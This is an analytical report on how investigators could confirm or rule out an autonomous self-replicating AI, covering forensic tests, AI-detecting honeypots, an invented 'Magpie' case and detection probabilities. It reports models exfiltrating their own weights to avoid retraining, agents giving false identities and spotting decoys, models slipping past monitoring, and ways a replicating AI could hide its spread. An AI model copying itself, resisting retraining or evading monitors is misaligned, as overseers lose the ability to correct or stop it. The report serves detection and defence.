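| OpenLife agents, 2026 | not reported, but they planned for copies to move | yes, through shared warnings | not shown | they ran on the open internet, current state unclear |

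## Tests that would settle a suspected case

Six steps would settle most suspected cases. The order matters because a takedown, for example, can destroy the logs that show which copy made which. Investigators need no separate step to confirm that the program is running now on real machines, since they find it on one. They should still ask AI companies whether one of their tests has leaked.

| Step | Result that supports the claim | Result that counts against it | Ordinary explanation it removes |
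|---|---|---|---|
| Capture a sample | The machine holds a model's weights or an agent's files, and the means to start copies | It holds only a small program that takes orders | Somebody's agent is logging in from elsewhere |
| Trace the lineage | A copy made a copy, which made another | Every copy came from the same server | An operator is installing the copies |
| Run the sample on an isolated network | The copy copies itself again without the original | It makes no copies, or only one generation | A person or outside server does the copying |
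| Cut off servers, accounts and paid services | Existing copies go on making new ones | New copies stop, or come from an unknown source | Somebody is running or funding a botnet |
| Compare early and late copies on fresh tasks | Late copies do better, but only with their inherited notes | They do no better, or do just as well without the notes | Later copies have faster computers or new code |
| Change the environment | The program finds a method that is in neither its code nor its notes | It repeats the old method or works through a fixed list | The program is a script |

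### Capture a sample

Investigators copy the infected machine's memory and disk before anyone restarts it, because some malware exists only in memory. They look for everything the program would need to copy itself. In the Hugging Face break-in, they would have found traces of commands but no model, since the models were running at OpenAI. The best evidence was at OpenAI, where outside investigators worked for a total of six days, according to METR.

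If the machine holds a model's weights, investigators can calculate the weight file's hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. If the hash matches that of a published open-weight model, this copy has not been retrained, so anything the program has learned must be stored elsewhere, probably in its notes. A different hash is weaker evidence of retraining, because compressing the weights also changes the hash.

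Investigators can sometimes use a decoy to collect a sample without waiting for a victim. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec ran one that posed as an unprotected AI model. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), attackers sent it their agent's complete instructions, which allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval. This was the "Skynet" agent from the headlines. Fadilpašić quotes Symantec's view that the design was "meant to sustain itself", with each compromise supporting the next. But the decoy recorded the instructions without carrying them out, so they are evidence of what the operators wanted but not of whether the agent achieved it.

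A sample also doesn't reveal how it got onto the machine. The owner may have downloaded the model and forgotten about it.

### Trace the lineage

Comparing files from different machines can show which copy descended from which. If the notes on machine A have 40 lines, those on B have the same 40 plus 6 more, and those on C have all 46 plus 3, the likely order is A, B, C. Shared mistakes are especially useful because two copies are unlikely to make the same odd error independently. Scholars reconstruct the family trees of medieval manuscripts in the same way, from errors that scribes copied.

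But an operator who installed three successive versions from one server would leave the same pattern in the files. Investigators therefore also need connection logs, which show where each machine got its copy. The strongest evidence would be that B sent the program to C while A was switched off. If all the copies came from one server, as with Mirai's loader, the program was not copying itself.

An intruder that controls a machine can change its logs. Records from internet providers and cloud companies are more reliable because the intruder usually can't reach them.

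### Run the sample on an isolated network

The test network needs at least three machines. Once the sample has copied itself from the first to the second, investigators disconnect the first. If the third machine then becomes infected, the infection must have come from the second.

The test network should have no physical connection to the internet. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a server meant to supply them with software, so a firewall that allows even one connection may not be enough. If the program depends on a commercial model, it will fail when cut off from that model. Investigators can provide a substitute inside the network, but the result then applies only to the program with that substitute.

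A run without any copying is weak evidence. Some malware stays inactive when it detects a test environment, and an AI agent may also behave differently if it suspects a test. It may also simply fail often. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, investigators need 29 failures in a row before the chance of such a run drops below 5 percent:

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

### Why Cohen's theorem doesn't prevent proof

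Cohen proved that no program can identify every virus without error, but this doesn't rule out a verdict on a single suspected case. Investigators have only one program to classify, they can run it, and they are allowed to answer "we don't know". If they see it make a copy and see that copy make another, they have proved that it can copy itself.

Proving that a program will never copy itself is harder. A virus might not copy itself until a certain date, or until a long calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether any given calculation will end. Investigators can often clear a simple program by reading its code, but they can hardly do so for an AI agent, whose next action depends on billions of weights.

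### Cut off what an operator could control

Investigators next ask companies and courts to shut down every command server, domain, cloud account, code repository and paid AI service that the program uses. They then count new copies, since old ones can remain for weeks without reproducing. If removals happen at random and a copy lasts ten days on average, about 5 percent of the old copies will still be there after 30 days:

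e^(−30/10) ≈ 0.05

If the copies stop reproducing, they depended on something that investigators removed. That doesn't prove a person was in charge, because an AI that had rented its own server would also stop once that server was cut off. Investigators have to find out who opened the server account and when.

If the copies continue, they may still have an operator. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign that ran from 3 October to 5 November 2026 on ARTEX, the downloadable attack system in the FBI's warning. The agents stole keys that give access to paid AI models, then used those models to steal more keys. Canceling one key would not have stopped them. But people were directing the agents, even telling them the order in which to work through countries.

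Many botnets accept only commands that carry the operator's digital signature, so each copy includes a key for checking signatures. Finding such a key in a suspected sample suggests that somebody planned to give it orders. A missing key is weaker evidence against an operator if the sample is an AI agent, because an agent might follow instructions in any web page or message it reads.

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) call distinguishing highly autonomous agents under human control from those outside it an unsolved challenge. Cutting off servers and money can show that a program doesn't need an operator, but it can't rule out that somebody has a way to stop the copies and has never used it. The absence of human control is the hardest of the four conditions to prove, and a careful investigator would probably report "no operator found after the following measures".

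### Compare early and late copies

The test for inherited learning needs three groups: early copies, late copies, and late copies without their inherited notes. Replacing the notes with irrelevant text of the same length is better than deleting them, because both groups of late copies then have the same amount to read.

If the late copies do better than the early ones but lose this advantage when investigators remove the notes, the improvement came from the notes. If they keep the advantage, it probably came from new code or a different model. Investigators must also check who wrote the notes, since an operator could have sent them. They can use the lineage for this, because a line in the notes that first appears in one copy and afterward only in its descendants probably came from that copy.

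### Change the environment

Investigators can also fix the weakness that the program normally exploits in one network and leave a second network unchanged as a control. If the program changes its method in both networks at the same time, it was probably following a schedule. If it changes only where the old method has stopped working, it is responding to the failure, which is roughly the criterion in the formal tests of agency.

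A new method counts as adaptation only if it is in neither the program's code nor its notes, and the situation is too unusual for a ready-made script to cover. Trying another attack after the first fails is not enough, because a script with twenty stored attacks would do the same.

Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) describes this kind of persistence in a real attack, in which an agent tried for two weeks to get login details from the AI company Perplexity. The attacker's files recorded 37 lines of attack that the agent had marked as dead ends. Later tasks returned to 19 of them and used the failure as the starting point for a new attempt. This is good evidence of goal-directed behavior, but the agent ran on Cairn, a system in which an operator sets the goal.

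### Honeypots for AI agents

Investigators often have to work out from an intruder's commands alone whether it is a script, a person or a language model. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes an early method from Palisade Research. Its decoy servers, at ten internet addresses, displayed hidden requests for any language model that might be reading. One request was to enter a made-up command that included the name of the first US president.

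An ordinary script can't answer the hidden question. A person can, but needs several seconds to read and type, while AI agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds in the researchers' own trials. Scripts were usually just as fast, so speed alone couldn't identify an agent. Palisade counted an intruder as a "potential" agent if it answered the hidden question and as "confirmed" if it was also fast. One intruder followed the hidden instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov think it was probably a person.

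By December 2025, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* dashboard listed 14 potential AI agents, three of them confirmed. Mittelsteadt and colleagues give the same numbers for early 2026, although the decoys had recorded more than four million further attempts by then. AI attackers may have been rare, or they may have stopped following the hidden instructions meant to expose them. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) found such instructions generally unreliable against the most advanced models, which recognize them and identify the server as hostile. @IT's *ARTEXを3分で陥落 AIハッカーを返り討ちにする“ハッカーほいほい”が有能過ぎた* reports that direct hidden instructions failed in all eight attempts in tests by the security company NebuSec. Palisade's count is therefore a poor guide to how common AI attackers are now.

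Pasquini and colleagues replaced the hidden instruction with an ordinary-looking requirement. The intruder must write a short record explaining the change it is making to get the passwords, and the researchers compare the wording with samples from known models. Their method picked the right model out of 15 about 90 percent of the time, partly because many agents gave their model's name when the decoy required one. However, agents gave false names in about a third of runs, and one agent running on Grok 4.6 identified itself in 69 different ways.

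To identify the harness, the decoy can leave a request unanswered and measure how long the intruder waits, since harnesses have different time limits. In a test with four harnesses, such probes identified the right one 92 percent of the time. The test measured how well the method distinguishes AI systems from each other, not from people. In a suspected case, the method could help show whether two copies use the same model and which company to ask for records.

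Amazon's cloud business, AWS, published a more recent case from its own decoy network in December 2026. An intruder found a server offering tools with no public documentation. It read their descriptions and, 348 milliseconds later, correctly used one to get fake login details, according to Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026). It then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) adds that it tried five ways of getting data out and changed its method after each failure.

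AWS reasoned that a person would have needed hours to understand the tools and would probably have made a typing error. It also reasoned that a fixed script could have kept up the pace but could not have used tools it wasn't written for. This argument is stronger than one based on speed alone, but AWS had only "moderate" confidence that the intruder was an autonomous agent.

Falling for a decoy is another clue, though a weak one, that an intruder is an AI. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* reports a test by the security company Horizon3 in which AI models fell for decoys 78.5 percent of the time and human hackers 37 percent. The likelihood ratio is 78.5 / 37, or about 2.1, so falling for one decoy roughly doubles the odds that an intruder is an AI rather than a person.

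Some agents can recognize decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite one that identified common honeypots in 97 percent of cases when its instructions described what to look for, and in 19 percent when they did not. Decoys that use a language model to write their replies are harder to spot, and in *Honeyval* (2026) they largely fooled the attacking agents.

The table compares the counts. They can't be added up or turned into a trend, because the decoys looked for different things.

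| Decoy | Period | Traffic | AI agents identified | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade | about three months, to January 2025 | 8,130,731 attempts | 8 potential | Reworr and Volkov |
| Palisade | total to December 2025 | 16,629,593 attempts | 14 potential, 3 confirmed | Palisade Research |
| Palisade | total to early 2026 | over 21 million attempts | 14 potential, 3 confirmed | Mittelsteadt and colleagues |
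| Symantec | summer 2026 | over 127,000 requests | one agent's instructions captured, no total given | Help Net Security |
| NebuSec | from 15 November 2026 | not given | 5 verified sessions | @IT |
| AWS | 12 months, published December 2026 | nearly 2 billion interactions a day | one detailed case, no total given | Computertrends |

None of these decoys was designed to test whether an agent had an operator. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest placing some near the things an agent without an operator would need, such as powerful chips, cloud logins and cryptocurrency. Investigators would still need to run the tests above on any agent that took the decoys, since criminals want the same things.

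### Three false positives

A person who reads an AI tool's suggestions and approves each command can look like an autonomous agent. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that pauses at decision points may indicate a person checking the work, but a model that reasons before acting can pause at the same points. The AWS intruder's longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when it changed strategy, and AWS still thought it was probably autonomous. How long the activity lasts is a better clue. In one campaign by the attacker who targeted Perplexity, a single AI worker created 276 follow-up tasks over 19.5 hours, which one person could hardly have approved step by step.

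A programmer can easily make a script wait for irregular periods, so irregular timing isn't evidence of thought. Investigators can compare the delays before easy and difficult steps. Random delays should average about the same before both, while a model usually takes longer over a difficult step. An unfamiliar task is a more decisive test, because adding delays doesn't help a script use a tool it wasn't written to use.

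*A hidden operator.* IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* describes Cairn agents that attacked East Asian universities for about 48 hours in September 2026. An operator gave them a list of targets and later directed them to more machines. The agents found an unknown security flaw without help, and someone watching only the victims' computers might have concluded that nobody was directing them. Amazon found the operator's instructions on the attackers' server, which was open to the internet. Perplexity's attacker and the operator of exploit_agent also left servers open, and a more careful operator would have been much harder to find.

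### The SOCK levels

"Self-replicating" could describe anything from a duplicated file to a worldwide worm. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) proposes two more precise scales, one for how far a program can copy itself and one for how well a copy can survive.

| Level | Replication | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies a file within its own folder | Ends when the program that started it ends |
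| 1 | Starts a new process on the same machine | Keeps running in the background |
| 2 | Copies itself to a neighboring container or virtual machine | A scheduler restarts it |
| 3 | Copies itself to a remote machine | Built into the operating system, so it restarts automatically |
| 4 | Spreads across a network | Hidden in the core of the operating system |
| 5 | Manages copies across many systems | Hidden beneath the operating system or in the hardware |

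Raizada and colleagues tested eight models on five tasks and recorded 26 successes in 40 combinations of model and task. The models reached level 2 on both scales, but no task went higher. One task, arranging regular restarts, could be passed with a harmless script in place of the agent, so it didn't require replication.

SOCK also gives each model an overall score, which is less useful for an investigation. It rewards speed and economy so strongly that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which passed two tasks, tied with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which passed all five. It also gives little credit for later generations. The part of the score for depth is

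D = 1 − e^(−0.75(d + 1))

where d is the number of generations of copies. D is 0.78 for one generation and 0.89 for two, an increase of only about 15 percent. The tests themselves stopped at one.

The levels don't measure intelligence, learning or independence, so Conficker would reach replication level 4 even though it contains no AI. A useful report would give both levels, the number of generations observed, and a separate finding for each of the four conditions.

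### An invented case

A hosting company notices that a customer's server is under heavy load every night, although the customer uses it only to store photographs. Investigators copy its memory and disk. They find a harness, a file of notes and an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, whose hash matches that of the published version. The customer didn't install any of it. The investigators call the program Magpie.

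The investigators find Magpie on 120 servers belonging to different companies. The notes suggest that server A infected B and that B infected C. An internet provider's connection records confirm this and show that A had been offline for two days when B infected C. On an isolated network, Magpie copies itself to a second machine. The investigators disconnect the first machine, and the second still infects a third, which shows that Magpie copies itself.

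The harness downloads a list of possible targets from a website every morning. A court orders the website's closure, and the investigators start counting new infections. This will take weeks, so they test for learning in the meantime. They give each group 60 new tasks:

| Group | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Early copies | 21 of 60 (35%) |
| Late copies with their notes | 39 of 60 (65%) |
| Late copies with irrelevant notes | 22 of 60 (37%) |

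If the notes made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 39 and 22 would occur by chance well under 1 percent of the time. The lineage shows that different copies wrote different parts of the notes and passed them on, so Magpie's later copies inherit what earlier ones learned.

The investigators then fix the weakness on the isolated network that Magpie uses to get in. After 11 hours it gets in through a misconfigured backup service, which neither its code nor its notes mention. On the unchanged network it keeps using the old method. By now newspapers are reporting that a self-replicating, self-learning AI is loose on the internet.

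The count of new infections arrives last. Without the target list, the 120 copies make only 48 new ones before their owners remove them. R is therefore 48 / 120, or 0.4, and if it stays there, Magpie will infect about 80 more servers in total and die out:

120 × (0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + …) = 80

In the fifth week, however, Magpie appears on 25 servers in another country. The notes on these new copies contain nothing that the known copies learned in the past two months, and the harness has the address of a new website. None of the known copies has contacted these servers. All 25 received their files from one rented machine, through an account that somebody opened four months before the first infection. No copy of Magpie existed then, so no copy could have opened it. The payments lead the police to a man who has the original files on his laptop.

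The investigators report replication level 4, persistence level 2 and at least two generations of copies. Magpie copies itself, learns, and is now running on real machines outside a test. But it doesn't act without an operator, because a man was maintaining it and released it again when it was dying out.

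## How much the lack of a confirmed case shows

Nobody has confirmed a case of an AI that meets all four conditions. This is strong evidence against an AI that somebody would probably have found by now, but weaker evidence against one that could easily go unnoticed.

### The detection calculation

Let p be the probability that a self-replicating AI is loose, before we take account of the fact that nobody has found one. Let d be the probability that somebody would have found and confirmed it by now if it is. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it exists although nobody has found it is

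p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 10 percent, a number chosen only for the example. If d is 95 percent, the result is

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6 percent. If d is only 30 percent, the probability falls much less, to about 7 percent.

A case is confirmed only if somebody notices the program, recognizes it as an AI that copies itself, and tells the public. If the chances of these steps are 90, 70 and 80 percent, d is about 50 percent, and the probability that such a program exists falls to about 5 percent. Recognition may be the hardest step, because someone who finds an unfamiliar program on a router will probably take it for ordinary malware.

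Some kinds of AI would also be easier to find than others. Suppose half of the 10 percent belongs to a conspicuous AI, with d at 95 percent, and half to a quiet one, with d at 30 percent. The total then falls to

(0.05 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.7) / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.9) = 0.04

or 4 percent, and more than nine-tenths of that belongs to the quiet AI. We can therefore nearly rule out some designs while learning little about others.

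### Traces of a large model

A large model needs data-center hardware, and copying it means moving a very large file. The largest model that copied itself in Palisade's May test had about 119 gigabytes of weights, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). Transferring that much data takes about 16 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, a fast server connection, and more than 26 hours at 10 megabits per second.

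The model ran on two H100 chips, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour. A thousand copies would use $3.6 million to $5.8 million worth of computing power a month. Somebody would have to pay for this or lose the use of their hardware.

Experts who spoke to Live Science thought moving hundreds of gigabytes around a company's monitored network would probably look suspicious. Air and colleagues are less confident that defenders would notice. Their agents transferred the weights with several different tools and set up each replica differently, so defenders have no fixed pattern to search for. Companies that work with AI also move large models and run busy servers every day. Without anyone suggesting it, some agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, and this would look like an ordinary download.

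But an AI that needs this hardware can't choose freely among millions of machines. Air and colleagues think finding suitable servers that are both reachable and vulnerable would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. Owners are also more likely to check on a server that costs thousands of dollars a month than on a TV box.

### Traces of a small model

A model with 26 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up

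26 billion × 4 / 8 = 13 billion bytes

or 13 gigabytes. Sending it at 10 megabits per second takes nearly three hours. Several hours of high-definition video use about as much data, so the download wouldn't stand out on a TV box. An upload of the same size from an infected home would be more unusual.

The model would run slowly. Anthropic measured 0.39 tokens per second on its 15 TV boxes, and at that speed a 1,000-token plan takes about 43 minutes. Those boxes were on one local network, and boxes in different homes would be slower. They would also have to exchange data constantly while the model was running.

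Tom's Hardware expects this traffic to be very easy to detect. That is probably true for an internet provider that looks for it. Providers found and quarantined devices infected with Mirai, but those devices sent a stream of random requests, which made them easier to identify than a device that contacts only a few others.

Hardly anyone monitors traffic between devices inside a home. In Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier explains that engineers write patches for phones and computers, but many cheap connected devices can't be patched at all. A manufacturer that doesn't fix its devices probably isn't checking them for infections either.

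### Traces of an agent that rents its model

An agent that copies only its text files transfers about a megabyte of data, which nobody would notice. But it leaves other traces, because it needs accounts for its servers and its model, and somebody gets the bills. The company that runs the model also receives every request the agent sends, including those in which it plans its next copy.

AI companies look for misuse, and Google disabled accounts linked to the PROMPTFLUX malware. But many customers legitimately ask agents to rent servers and install software. If an AI spread its requests over many stolen accounts, they could be hard to distinguish from legitimate ones until the account owners noticed unexpected charges.

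The table gives rough guesses at d for about 1,000 copies active for six months, except in the last row, which is for a much smaller group. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and other people could reasonably choose different ones.

| Design | Main traces | Who might notice | Guess at d | What remains of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model on data-center hardware | Huge files, busy chips, high costs | Server owners, cloud companies | 95% | 0.6% |
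| Agent that rents its model | Accounts, bills, recorded requests | Model companies, account owners | 80% | 2% |
| Small model on home devices | Long uploads, constant traffic between homes | Internet providers | 60% | 4% |
| A few dozen quiet copies of any design | Few | Whoever happens to inspect the right machine | 30% | 7% |

### Network telescopes

A network telescope is a block of internet addresses that no device uses, so any request that arrives there is a mistake or comes from a random search of the internet. Researchers counted Mirai infections with one that covered 4.7 million of the roughly 4.3 billion addresses in the older and smaller of the internet's two address systems, or about one in 900. A worm that tried 200 random addresses an hour would reach it in about five hours on average.

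An AI could avoid network telescopes by working from a list of devices it knows exist. It could also infect other devices in the same home, as Kimwolf's operators did, without sending anything to an unused address.

Telescopes can also record a program that nobody notices. In 2012, an anonymous researcher installed a program on about 420,000 poorly protected devices and used them to survey the internet. The network, called the Carna botnet, attracted little attention until its creator published the results in March 2013. Researchers in California then searched their telescope's stored data and found Carna's requests.

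### Internet-wide scans

Scanners instead send a request to each public address and record which ones respond. *Silent Brothers* describes how SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that maps the internet, searched for computers running Ollama, a popular program for using open-weight models. Over 293 days, they found 175,108 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries. They saw 36 percent of these only once, while about 23,000 appeared persistently and produced most of the activity.

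Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) had earlier counted only about 10,600 public servers, of which 1,500 answered a test question. The later project probably counted so many more because it added up every address it found over nearly ten months. A scan that checked only Ollama's default port, the numbered channel on which it normally accepts requests, would have missed more than a quarter of the servers in the earlier count.

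People install Ollama for many ordinary reasons, so these exposed servers are not evidence of self-replication. But a replicating AI could go unnoticed among them. Nearly half advertised that their models could use tools, and SentinelLABS couldn't determine the type of network for up to 19 percent of the servers.

The scans would also miss an AI that took the simple precaution of leaving Ollama's default network setting alone. Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on unless its owner changes that setting to expose it to the internet.

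### Security companies and their blind spots

Security companies can see inside the computers that run their software and the networks they investigate. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarizes Mandiant's 2025 investigations. Intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone noticed, and for a median of 122 days in espionage cases. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of all cases.

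Spies using BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders hidden access to a network, went unnoticed for much longer, nearly 400 days. BRICKSTORM runs on equipment such as routers, which usually can't run security software, and it can stay in memory without being saved to disk. Many organizations delete their logs after 90 days, so those that found BRICKSTORM later than that could no longer see how it had got in.

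All of these figures come from intrusions that somebody eventually discovered. If others are still hidden, the true median is higher.

Model companies can't see what happens when people run open-weight models on their own hardware. No model company could detect or cut off the worm that Guan and colleagues built, for example, because the worm runs its model on the machines it infects.

### How long known botnets and worms went unnoticed

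Past outbreaks give a rough idea of how long a spreading program can remain unknown to the public.

| Program | Active from | Publicly identified | Time unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | 2 November 1988 | The same night | Hours |
| Mirai | 1 August 2016 | 31 August 2016 | One month |
| Stuxnet | June 2009 | June 2010 | One year |
| VPNFilter | 2016 or earlier | May 2018 | At least 17 months |

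Stuxnet and VPNFilter were much quieter than the other two. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have made Stuxnet, a worm, to sabotage Iran's nuclear program. It did little on computers that weren't its target. VPNFilter infected about 500,000 routers and storage devices before researchers at the network company Cisco described it.

A self-replicating AI released in the summer of 2026 could therefore still be undiscovered at the end of the year, especially if it did little to draw attention. It would be much more surprising if one had been spreading undiscovered for five years.

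### The argument that it would hide

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that an AI able to replicate could spread around the world, hide its operations and resist attempts to shut it down. The paper describes a possible future. Some people use the same idea to explain why nobody has found such an AI yet, which is a stronger claim and needs four premises:

1. The AI has the skill to hide.
2. It has a motive to hide.
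3. It can hide and still spread.
4. Nobody caught an earlier, clumsier version.

### Skill

AI models have already done things that their developers didn't notice for weeks or months. In May 2026 Robert Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, discussed a METR study of whether models could start running without permission inside four AI companies. The study concluded that the models had the means, motive and opportunity to do so on a small scale. METR's tester at Anthropic found unmonitored cloud jobs and monitoring software that a model could easily talk its way past.

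The same tester found that the models were "comically bad" at important parts of the process and couldn't yet do serious damage, but this has become a weaker reason to doubt that such an AI exists as models have improved. Model size is a better reason. The most capable models need hardware that is hard to hide on, and the ones that fit on cheap devices couldn't complete the replication sequence by themselves in Anthropic's October test.

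Laboratory worms provide little evidence about how well a self-replicating AI could hide. Guan and colleagues' worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines on a 33-machine network within a week, and in one run it reached seven generations. But the researchers deliberately gave it no instructions or tools for concealing its activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore calls the result stronger evidence of adaptation than of covert operation.

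### Motive

Almost any long-term goal gives an AI a reason to hide, even if it doesn't value its own survival, because shutdown would make the goal harder to achieve. Air and colleagues expect this reason to matter more as companies train models to work on longer tasks. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent without that training.

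That experiment used unusual conditions to bring the behavior out. Air and colleagues also note that UK AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, although the models' scores on the skills it requires rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. They think current systems may have no lasting motive to replicate.

A person could supply the motive instead. NDTV's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Devices* reports that Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois considers people who use AI for hacking a bigger threat currently than AI that goes rogue. A criminal could tell an AI to stay hidden, release it and later lose control of it. This makes the premise fairly easy to accept, but the AI would at first have had an operator, who might have left traces.

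### Hiding while spreading

A program that contacts fewer machines is harder to notice, but it also makes fewer copies. In the earlier example, each copy of a worm tries 200 addresses an hour and lasts 300 hours, which gives a reproduction number, R, of 3. If each copy makes only 20 attempts an hour, R falls to 0.3 and the worm dies out.

The worm can survive if being quiet makes its copies last longer. If they last 3,000 hours, or 125 days, R is 3 again. That lifetime isn't absurd, since the median spy in Mandiant's data went unnoticed for about as long. But the worm would take about 43 days to double instead of 104 hours. After 200 days, roughly the time between Palisade's test and late November 2026, one copy would have grown to about 25, so a quiet AI that started recently would still be rare.

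A larger population is harder to hide. Air and colleagues point out that making a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, while an organization typically takes days to detect an intruder. But the public could learn about the AI as soon as one victim recognized it. Suppose each victim has the same small chance of finding it every day, and half find it within 122 days. With 100 victims, the median time until the first discovery is only

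122 / 100 ≈ 1.2 days

This assumes that the discoveries are independent. If all the copies are on the same kind of router and nobody can inspect routers of that kind, a hundred copies may be almost as hard to find as one.

### The missing clumsy versions

If AI models gradually get better at replicating, we would expect some attempts to fail and leave evidence before one succeeded without being detected. In Palisade's test, the largest Qwen model gained full control of the target in 30 of the 47 runs in which it agreed to try, but produced a working copy in only 9. At that rate, an AI would leave more than two compromised machines without a working copy for each one with a copy.

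Someone who believes in a hidden AI can reply that victims saw these failures and took them for ordinary break-ins. That may be right in some cases, especially if the AI never finished transferring the model. Its developers could also have tested it on private machines until it worked well, or its abilities may have improved suddenly. In Palisade's test, Claude's success rate rose from 16 percent with Opus 4.5 to 81 percent with Opus 4.6, which was released about three months later.

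The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models show that clumsy, unauthorized AI activity can be discovered, though sometimes only after months. These were failures of control, but none is known to have involved a model copying itself, so we have not seen the failed replicators that this premise has to explain away.

### When the argument becomes untestable

Each premise is plausible enough to take seriously, but the argument needs all four. If someone gives each a probability of 70 percent, assuming the ones before it are true, the probability of all four is

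0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24

If an AI would certainly have been found unless all four were true, d is 76 percent, and the 10 percent from the first example falls to about 2.6 percent. Concealment makes the lack of a confirmed case weaker evidence that no such AI exists, but it is still evidence.

The lack of a confirmed case isn't evidence that the AI exists, even if the AI hides perfectly. Perfect concealment makes d zero, and the formula then gives p, so a probability of 10 percent stays at 10 percent. Anyone who argues that the lack of cases shows how clever the AI must be is counting the assumption of concealment twice, and needs other evidence to raise the probability.

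A believer can keep the claim testable by saying in advance where the AI is and how common it is. Suppose they claim that it has infected one in 1,000 Android TV boxes of a certain model. If investigators inspect 3,000 of those boxes at random, the chance that they find no infected box is

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

provided they can recognize the AI when they see it. Finding none would then be good evidence against the claim.

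If the believer responds to every such result by claiming that the AI has another ability, such as erasing itself from any machine somebody is about to inspect, then no possible observation would count against the argument. The believer could also say that the AI has stopped contacting other machines to avoid detection, but then it would no longer be copying itself to them.
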